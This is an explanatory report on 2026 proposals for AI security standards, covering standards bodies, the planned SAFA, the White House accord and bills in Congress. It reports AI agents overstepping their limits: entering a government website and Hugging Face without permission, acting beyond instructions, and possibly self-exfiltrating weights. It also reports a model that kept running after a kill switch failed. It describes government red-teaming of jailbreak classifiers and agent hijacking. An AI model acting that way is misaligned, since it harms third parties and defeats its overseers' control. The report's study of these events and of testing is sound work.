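# Joint government and company standards for AI security, and the international standardisation of AI research

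## What an AI security standard is and who writes standards

A standard is an agreed written specification of how to do, build, measure or document something. Manufacturers follow standards for screw threads, mains plugs and the thickness of bank cards. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. An AI security standard specifies how to protect AI systems from theft and attack, or how to prevent serious harm when people misuse them or when they take actions that nobody authorised.

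Most of the present argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that build these models know the most about them and would have to follow any standard for them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned an industry body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and in September 2026 the White House reached a voluntary accord with leading developers on internal controls and outside audits. Other people want public officials to write the standards, alone or with the companies. No matter who writes it, a standard that one country adopts does not bind laboratories in another, and developers work in several countries.

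### One aim in four forms

People use "principle", "standard", "regulation" and "test" loosely, but the differences are easier to see when the terms are applied to a single aim, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. The weights are the learned numbers that make a model work. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it and without the developer's restrictions on its use.

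A principle can state the aim of AI security in a few words. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, includes "Robustness, security and safety" among its AI principles, which the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* presents alongside several similar lists. A developer who accepts that principle has agreed to protect its model weights in some way, but an outsider could not use the principle to check whether the protection is adequate.

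A standard supplies the method. For example, the software company OPAQUE has a specification, the Weight Custody Manifest, that locks AI weights to approved hardware, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. It is meant to make a stolen copy of the weights unusable on an unapproved machine. OPAQUE's public demonstration runs on synthetic evidence and not on real chips, so it shows more about the format than about the protection. Calling the specification a standard is also a slight stretch, because any company can publish a specification and invite others to use it, and it becomes a standard in the full sense when others agree to it.

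A regulation makes protection compulsory. In Illinois, for example, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, from 1 January 2027 the Act requires large frontier developers to adopt cybersecurity safeguards against theft of the weights, tampering and unauthorised access. Someone still has to decide which safeguards are good enough, and a published standard is an obvious place for a court or regulator to look.

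A test produces a finding about one system on one date. For example, a developer might hire skilled attackers to spend a month trying to copy the weights out of a data centre and record how far they got, a kind of mock attack known as red-teaming. In October 2026 three American agencies advised developers to red-team their controls before relying on them, and to pay particular attention to channels for copying weights, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. But a red-teaming result means little without a standard that sets how hard the attackers must try and what counts as a pass. A government can also test against unpublished criteria. By early August 2026 the White House had finalised a voluntary framework under which companies give officials access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Weeks later the framework was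 still confidential, and CBS News noted in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that outsiders could not tell what standards the companies had to meet.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles on AI contain only general principles, even though people from technology companies contributed to them. King Charles III brought around 60 people from the technology industry to Dumfries House, his residence in Scotland, in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then developed the principles in confidential talks and published them on 4 December. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), contributors included participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, along with people from government, universities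 and civil society.

Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) lists ten principles in order. The first five describe AI as vital to progress, call caution with the most advanced systems common sense, and say that AI must benefit people and the environment, that anyone with power over AI must answer for how they use it, and that people must keep responsibility for the gravest decisions. The remaining five say that all this applies to the physical world as well as the digital one, that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, that its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and that it should widen fulfilling work and access to education.

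Some passages come closer to a requirement. Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI* reports that the text calls for rigorous testing before deployment and for international agreement on "red lines" in areas such as biological weapons. The National quotes the text as saying that developers and deployers should "share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". But neither Ditchley's announcement nor the press reports mention a particular test, a passing score or an inspector. Two companies could disagree widely about how much testing is rigorous and both claim to follow the principles.

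Ditchley says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to frame values and limits for judging later choices. Reports differ on what the companies committed to. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in listing several of them as signatories and says it is unclear whether the text is binding. Eastern Eye calls it non-binding, and Ditchley mentions only people who contributed. It is safe to say only that the companies helped to write the text.

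Stopping there is defensible, because rival firms, officials and charities can agree within three months that prudence is common sense, but would probably not have agreed on a number. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praising the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about values. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, also welcomed the principles and listed the work they leave to engineers, much of which standards could cover: settling who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring systems as they change, and being ready to intervene when something goes wrong.

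### Why "security" and "safety" overlap

In engineering, security usually concerns attacks on a system, and safety concerns harm that comes from it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), National Security Agency (NSA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) make almost the same distinction in their practices of October 2026. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of what the agencies call an "SI control incident". In an SI control incident, one or more agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's controls. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use instead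 of "artificial intelligence".

Model weights show why the same measure is so often described as both security and safety. A foreign intelligence service might break in and copy the weights, which is a security failure. An agent might also copy its own weights to an outside server without instruction, and most people would call that a safety failure. The agencies recommend giving agents the least access they need, restricting their network connections to a short approved list and routing traffic through a monitored gateway. A gateway that stops one kind of copying will often stop the other. Theft also leads to safety problems, because a thief can remove the safeguards and use the model for whatever the developer had blocked.

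The label can still affect whether developers must report an incident. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the episode is not primarily a control incident. Developers may have a legal duty to report a cybersecurity incident to CISA, but the agencies ask them to share details of control incidents voluntarily.

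Some harms fall under only one of the terms "safety" and "security". A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice is unsafe even if nobody has attacked it, and a company could protect its weights perfectly while selling a model that helps customers attack power grids. The names of public bodies don't reliably show which problems they work on. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 but continued to test what frontier models can do.

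### Kinds of standard

Standards do different jobs, and a call for "AI standards" may mean any of four things.

A terminology standard fixes the meaning of words. ISO/IEC 22989, first published in 2022, defines basic terms such as "AI system" and "machine learning". Shared definitions matter for security because a standard against theft cannot work until its writers agree on what counts as theft. One case they must settle is distillation, in which an outsider extracts valuable capabilities from an advanced model without access to its weights, typically by training another model on its answers. A bill now before the US Congress would have NIST and industry define distillation attacks as part of writing standards against them.

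A measurement standard specifies how to measure something and report the result. ISO/IEC TS 4213, also from 2022, does this for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories such as "spam" and "not spam". Two laboratories that follow it should get comparable results. It does not set a minimum accuracy for classifiers.

A management standard sets requirements for how an organisation is run. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires an AI management system, which includes a policy, named responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a routine for correcting faults. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the standard. The certificate is evidence that the company has these procedures and follows them, but it does not show that the company's model weights could withstand any particular attacker.

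A performance threshold sets a level that a product must reach. AI has few agreed thresholds, and the clearest are for narrow uses. NIST's guideline on logging in to online services, SP 800-63B, covers face and fingerprint matching, and its 2025 revision allows a system to accept the wrong person no more than once in 10,000 attempts. No comparable number is in general use for frontier models. The first complaint in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, is that AI has no agreed way to identify when a model becomes dangerous, whereas nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories with required safeguards for each.

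### The bodies and their votes

Seven organisations come up repeatedly in discussions of AI standards. They differ most in who decides.

- The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a private association of national standards bodies, one for each member country, and each full member has one vote. A company takes part by sending experts through its national body, such as BSI in Britain or ANSI in the United States, and has no vote of its own at the international level.
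- The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does similar work for electrical and electronic technology, and its national committees hold the votes. ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI, which produced the three ISO/IEC documents above.
- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency. Companies and universities can join and draft, but governments hold the votes in a formal decision.
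- The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association. Depending on the project, the voters are individual experts or organisations, so a company can have a direct vote.
- CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their national members vote, with more weight for larger countries, and some of the results are harmonised standards, which support European Union laws.
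- NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It has no voting members: its staff write a text, usually invite comments on a draft, and decide.

NIST's centre for AI testing and standards began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* and other reports.

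### Three ways to write a standard

A government can write a standard alone. The October practices came close to this, because the three agencies took feedback from members of a NIST consortium group on agents but wrote the practices and made the decisions themselves. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would give officials a much larger task. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to set and publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

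Companies can also write standards without government, either individually or through a shared body such as the planned SAFA. They can draw on their own engineers and revise the text quickly when the models change.

In joint standard-writing, public officials and company staff both draft, vote on or approve the text. Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed a version of this in the AI Cyber Defense Act on 22 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, NIST would work with industry on voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation attacks. A separate roundtable, including AI companies and the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, would develop voluntary standards for using AI in cyber defence. NIST would have 180 days from enactment to start. When MeriTalk reported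 on the bill, it had only reached a House committee.

The argument for writing standards jointly is that companies and governments each know things the other doesn't. A developer's staff know where the model weights are stored, how many machines load them, which employees can reach them and which security controls would halt training. Intelligence agencies know which foreign services are trying to steal the weights and how, and much of that knowledge is classified. Governments can also make a standard compulsory, which no company can do to its rivals.

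Companies that help write AI security standards may end up setting their own rules. Stuart Russell, who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but told the BBC that companies cannot go on deciding alone what happens, as Infobae reports. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* objects that a handful of developers already write their own safeguards with almost no oversight. Including officials in the drafting partly addresses this, since they can refuse a weak text. But a company may still press for the safeguards it already has, or for a threshold it already passes, and officials can object only if they know enough to notice. Much of what they know about frontier models comes from the companies.

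## The 2026 proposals for a standards body for advanced AI

Much of the 2026 argument about a standards body started with Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind. On 14 July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called on the United States to create a body that would test the most capable AI models before release. AI companies would pay for most of it and the federal government would oversee it. The White House considered a similar plan, but it stalled. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then planned their own body, SAFA, with no government oversight. Other people want each company to look after its own safety, or want the government to write and enforce the rules.

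### How Hassabis's body would work

The body would first decide which models count as frontier models by choosing benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks that produce a score) and setting thresholds on them. Any model that reached the thresholds would be "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer published the weights. Other models would be exempt, and Hassabis gives those of start-ups and universities as examples. Unlike a list of companies or a limit on training costs, benchmark scores can still identify a dangerous model if somebody finds a cheap way to build one. By setting the thresholds, the body would also decide how far its own authority reaches, and a small change could bring a competitor in or leave one out.

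Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Hassabis gives no minimum, so a developer that submitted a model three days before launch would still comply. He would also encourage these developers to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff, maintain strong internal cybersecurity and fund safety research. Only the vetting and cybersecurity directly address theft of model weights, and the rest of the plan mostly concerns what a model might do or help people do.

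Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories where national security is at stake. They might also check whether agents try to bypass safety guardrails or show signs of deception. Hassabis adds checks on good practice, such as whether a developer watermarks AI-generated images and whether a model's reasoning is in text people can read. The body would revise its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first, and drop any that had become too easy.

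Hassabis expects the new body to depend on the companies' knowledge only at first, when they would help design its tests. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to do well on them without making it any safer. To stop depending on the companies, the body would have to hire people whom they also want to hire, and buy enough computing power for large-scale testing. He therefore thinks the funding must be substantial and will probably come mostly from industry.

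In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis described a board made up mostly of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award in computer science. Industry, government and open-source developers would also have seats. He had already briefed the Trump administration, the heads of other AI companies and European officials, and wanted the body running before the end of the year.

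Review would become compulsory once the tests had proved "effective and robust". A frontier model would then have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis thinks this could follow quickly, but he doesn't say who would judge whether the tests were good enough, or which law would stop a company from releasing a model that failed. Congress would probably have to pass such a law.

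Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the danger became serious enough. He does not say who would call the slowdown, what the developers would stop doing or how anyone would check. Once review was compulsory, the body could delay releases by raising the pass mark, but companies could still train their next models in the meantime. Slowing training would require either a legal power to do so or an agreement among rivals, and such an agreement could breach competition law.

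### FINRA as the model

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes and enforces their rules, monitors daily trading for manipulation and insider dealing, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its members' fees fund this work. Its by-laws require more public governors than industry governors on its board.

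FINRA's authority comes from federal law. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to it, so a firm that dislikes the rules can't leave and carry on trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, approves most of its rule changes and hears appeals from the firms and brokers FINRA punishes.

Unlike brokers, AI developers are not required to join a standards body, and no federal agency supervises them as the SEC supervises FINRA and the brokers. Copying FINRA would therefore mean choosing or creating a supervisor as well as a standards body. Hassabis calls for federal oversight but does not name the agency that would provide it.

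FINRA is also a loose comparison for testing. It mostly regulates how firms and their staff behave, and seldom judges a product before it goes on sale. Testing an AI model before release is closer to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the FAA comparison. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that he wants a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release.

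One argument for Hassabis's slower start is that nobody yet knows which tests work. A compulsory test that measured the wrong thing would hold up harmless models and let dangerous ones through. But Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have advanced cyber capabilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats. If he is right, there isn't much time for a voluntary period, during which a developer could decline to submit a dangerous model.

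### The June order

Six weeks before Hassabis's essay appeared, President Trump signed an order on giving officials access to unreleased AI models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several departments 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations and the voluntary framework for giving officials up to 30 days' access. The director of the NSA uses the process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The framework was finalised in August, and developers can also use it to ask the government whether a model is covered.

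The order's 30 days come before the developer releases the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The partners get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, and the public may have to wait longer. Hassabis counts his 30 days back from release, so the two periods could start on different dates for the same model. His tests would also cover biology and deception, while the order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities.

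The order specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises the government to require a licence, permit or clearance before a developer releases a model. This limits what officials can do under the order, but it doesn't prevent Congress from creating such a requirement.

The White House abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical draft of the order in late May, after inviting leading AI executives, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The main difference was that the May draft was tougher, allowing up to 90 days of government access. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version also gave the Secretary of Commerce a consulting role.

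Later that month, according to Axios, the government issued an export-control order that stopped distribution of Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established rules or procedure to follow. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted.

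Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". It helps to explain why a company might want a regulator, since it is easier to plan around a regulator that publishes its procedure than a government that can freeze a product overnight. The June order did little to reduce this uncertainty because neither the benchmark nor the access framework was public.

### From a supervised body to SAFA

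Hassabis's plan quickly found support among technology executives. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists Mustafa Suleyman and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and Aaron Levie of the software company Box. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy cite a Bloomberg report of 17 July in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which said the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

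That proposal got as far as a draft executive order. Most public information about its failure comes from one article based on unnamed sources, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. According to Stan's (2026) summary of the article, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. A longer Chinese summary, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that work stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

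On 15 September OpenAI said publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information reported the plan to run SAFA without government oversight. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A news aggregator claimed that SAFA formally launched in October, but this is unconfirmed and would have been ahead of the companies' timetable, so it is safer to treat SAFA as a plan.

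李 lists four jobs for SAFA. SAFA would support outside testing of models before deployment, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and accredit independent auditors. It would also turn the principles in companies' existing voluntary safety promises into standards by specifying what companies must do to keep those promises.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or, if so, how it would divide the work with NIST's centre for AI, which already does some testing. Some members thought the centre lacked the resources to cover increasingly complex models and wanted more tests to supplement its work. The group had not settled the membership rules either. It did not expect Meta and many open-source developers to be in the first round of evaluations, although SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models reached its thresholds.

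The group had also discussed who might lead SAFA. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Others under discussion included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as a scientific adviser, Beth Barnes, the founder of the AI testing organisation METR. Choosing people from both parties might help SAFA deal with future administrations but would not give it legal authority.

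Stan describes SAFA as based on FINRA, but SAFA would lack the parts of FINRA that rest on federal law. No law would require developers to join, and no agency would approve SAFA's rules or hear appeals. The companies have not announced any enforcement powers. Without such powers, SAFA could publish a company's failure or withdraw its approval, but either step would matter only if customers, insurers or governments cared about the approval.

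The main argument for starting anyway is speed. Three companies can agree on a form for reporting incidents without waiting for Congress, and a later regulator could adopt or improve it. Their engineers would also have tried the rules in practice before anyone made them compulsory. However, 李 quotes someone involved in the Frontier Model Forum, an older body with similar aims that the same three companies founded with Microsoft. This person warned that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation to answer public concern, and that it may not solve the problem.

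### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, Trump signed an accord with the heads of six companies. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists them as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The voluntary accord allows for later regulation but relies mostly on measures the companies take themselves. Trump has called for "self-policing" in the industry.

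The companies agreed on dates when they met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to a White House account reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also announce by then how it will put internal controls in place, including controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance with the accord.

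These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September. In January, anyone can check whether Meta or Nvidia has an outside auditor. It will be harder to tell whether the audits are any good, because the milestones don't specify what the minimum standards contain or whether all six companies will use the same ones. The auditors are also due a month before the standards, so they may start work with little to audit against. SAFA's scheme for accrediting auditors could help with this, but probably not by the end of December.

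### Zuckerberg's case for leaving safety to each company

Zuckerberg signed the accord but rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's position is that no public or private body should govern AI safety and that each company should ensure its own products are safe. This is compatible with an accord under which each company hires its own auditor, as long as the auditors do not all apply the same standard.

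His main argument, as reported in Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), is that AI companies already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. A company whose model does serious damage can lose customers and face lawsuits. Its engineers also know the model better than an outside body would, and can change a safeguard in a day without waiting for a committee. Unlike separate standards, a common one could also spread a single mistake to every company that follows it.

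Zuckerberg's position gained some support in September, when OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns without a standards body telling it to. But Fladgate also reports that an automated kill switch failed on 20 September, and a model kept running for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. These failures happened even though the incentives Zuckerberg describes were already in place.

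Companies also have less incentive to prevent harm to outsiders. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website for health insurance statistics without permission. The government was not buying a product from OpenAI at the time, so it could not punish the company by taking its business elsewhere. A company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing this kind of harm, including attacks on third parties that use a stolen model. The prospect of a lawsuit might provide the missing incentive, but only if the victim can trace the damage to a particular company and prove fault.

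### Rules written by government

A coalition of advocacy groups told the US Senate in a letter on 16 September that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI 2026), and its signatories include groups as different as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They accept that voluntary transparency is progress, but point out that companies decide how far it goes. They want compulsory independent audits, and they ask Congress to let states pass stricter laws.

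*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, from November 2026, is a short plan for a system of this kind and does not name its author. Under the plan, federal agencies would set hazard levels, modelled partly on the biosafety levels used in laboratories. It also covers checking and punishment.

To carry out checks, the government would place a permanent team of federal examiners inside each company that develops the most advanced models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* compares them to the officials who oversee large banks and nuclear power plants. The examiners would have full access to buildings and models, and would review safeguards while a model was still being built. They would deal only with national security, with no say over business decisions or what a chatbot may write. The argument for having them on site is that examiners who arrive after an incident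 are too late to prevent it.

The penalties would apply to AI in high-risk military and intelligence work. Contractors would have to assess risks, submit to independent testing before deployment and tell the government about known risks and serious incidents. Companies could face civil liability if they knowingly hid a serious risk, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented how safe their systems were. According to the framework, legal protections written for makers of traditional weapons can currently shield AI companies from liability even for risks they should have foreseen.

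This plan would make officials less dependent on companies for information about models, because examiners could look for themselves. But the examiners would need to understand what they saw, and the people best able to do so mostly work for AI companies, at salaries a federal agency would struggle to match. The plan also does not specify what happens when an examiner and a company disagree. Examiners are to "identify and address" risks, but the text gives them no explicit power to stop a release.

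Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in Congress on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and after major changes. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. Gottheimer wants the NSA to do this because, he says, outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

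Amodei went further on 30 November, when he published an outline for legislation that would require developers to assess risks before they train an advanced model, use it internally or sell it. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, independent testers would examine models and the government could block unsafe ones. He also raised the possibility of a 60- to 90-day wait before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. This is much more definite than Hassabis's clause about a slowdown, because it specifies which activity would stop and for how long. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

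### Sanders's case for a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, thinks AI is a national emergency. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* describes his bill with Representative Greg Casar to create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would have to suspend development of advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in most functions or could threaten humanity. The government could break up companies that violated the law, and executives could spend decades in prison.

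Sanders argues that AI threatens jobs, health and the future of humanity, and that it gives a few companies far too much power. If he is right about the size of the threat, it makes little sense to let companies continue building AI while a committee works out how to measure the danger. Stuart Russell, other experts and the heads of some AI companies have warned that advanced AI could end in disaster. Governments usually set safety rules before they let a company build something that its own managers think might kill large numbers of people.

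The ban would still need a standard, because computers have been better than people at some tasks for decades. Somebody would have to decide which functions count, how to test them and when a model is better at "most" of them. The second half of the definition, whether a system could threaten humanity, is harder to assess because it depends partly on who uses the system and what it is connected to. A vague definition would give the new department a great deal of discretion, but if the definition were precise, developers could keep their models just below the threshold.

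Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when Democrats will control Congress. AP expects some Republicans may support new limits on AI, but notes that Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. If he vetoed the bill, it would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to become law.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Who writes the standard | Who pays | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
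|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body | The body, with help from companies at first | Mostly industry | The body, federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later the body, for the US market |
| June order | Federal officials; the cyber benchmark is classified | The federal government | Federal officials | Nobody under the order |
| SAFA (planned) | SAFA | Not announced | Outside testers; SAFA's own role is undecided | No power announced |
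| White House accord | Apparently each company | Each company hires its auditor | Internal teams and external auditors | The company |
| Zuckerberg's position | Each company | Each company | Each company | The company |
| November framework | Federal agencies | Not specified | Federal examiners inside companies | Not specified |
| American AI Security Act | The Commerce Department, with the NSA and others | Not specified | The NSA | The NSA, in most cases, if it meets its deadline |
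| Amodei's outline | Not specified | Not specified | Independent testers | The government |
| Sanders's bill | A new federal department | Not specified | Not specified | The law stops development until requirements exist |

The schemes also differ in what happens when a standard or review is late, which is likely when models change every few months. Under Sanders's bill, a delay keeps development suspended, so companies would have a strong reason to help regulators finish. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer may deploy the model if the government fails to complete its review in time. This protects companies from an agency that never answers, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing a deadline. Under Hassabis's plan, review stays voluntary until the tests are good enough, so companies that helped to design the tests could have an interest in delaying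 them.

The plans also differ in when a model is examined. Hassabis's body and the June order deal with models that are nearly ready for release. Amodei's outline starts before training, and the November framework's examiners would be present while the model was being built. Several of the incidents that alarmed people in 2026 happened before release. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, during a safety test. A rule that applied only when a company put a model on the market would not have prevented the break-in.

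## How governments and companies write rules together, and how the rules become binding

American officials and AI companies had been working together for almost two years when Hassabis published his essay. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily signed agreements that let NIST's AI centre, now CAISI, test their models. The centre later renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

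The agreements cover research and testing, and don't create a committee to write standards. They are still useful evidence on joint standard-writing because they show whether officials know enough about frontier models to add to what developers know.

### What each side brings

On 12 September 2025 both companies published accounts of the work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The American centre, then called CAISI, found two previously unknown weaknesses that, in some circumstances, would have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The testers thought at first that OpenAI's other protections made the weaknesses useless, but when they combined the weaknesses with an attack that hijacks the agent,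 it worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked on the safeguards that stop people from using OpenAI's models to cause biological harm. Between May and August 2025, its testers and OpenAI's engineers met about once a week. The testers attacked a prototype, the engineers strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again. The testers also sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. The reports led to changes in the product, in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and in how it trained the programs that monitor conversations.

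Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work by both government teams, who tested Anthropic's classifiers, which are meant to detect jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions). The teams found several kinds of weakness, some before release and some after. One attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned the safeguard instead of patching it, since a patch would have stopped only that attack.

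The two companies gave the testers similar access: unreleased versions of safeguards, models with some or all of their restrictions removed, internal documents on what the safeguards should block, and data on how the monitoring programs judged each attempt. OpenAI also switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. A real attacker would have none of this help, so the testers could find faults that few attackers would find on their own, but their success rate doesn't measure how often a real attacker would succeed.

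In return, Anthropic says, governments bring expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how). The American centre can also call on other agencies. It chairs a taskforce on AI and national security that had participants from more than 10 agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. These agencies include the NSA and the Department of Energy, which have knowledge of cyberattacks and nuclear weapons that a company can't gain by hiring more engineers.

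Both accounts come from companies that benefit from looking cooperative and that chose which weaknesses to describe. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the tests led to security improvements but gives no figures. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought that the safeguards had become much stronger, and that by the end a general way around them took sophisticated methods and set off many alerts. But a company has little reason to invent serious faults in its own product, so the accounts are fairly good evidence that officials can find problems that developers have missed, at least when the developers give them a lot of access.

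### From joint tests to a joint text

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* reported that it had already completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models. The new agreements let officials from across the government take part, sometimes in classified settings. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton wrote that technology companies could not carry out tests tied to national security on their own, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

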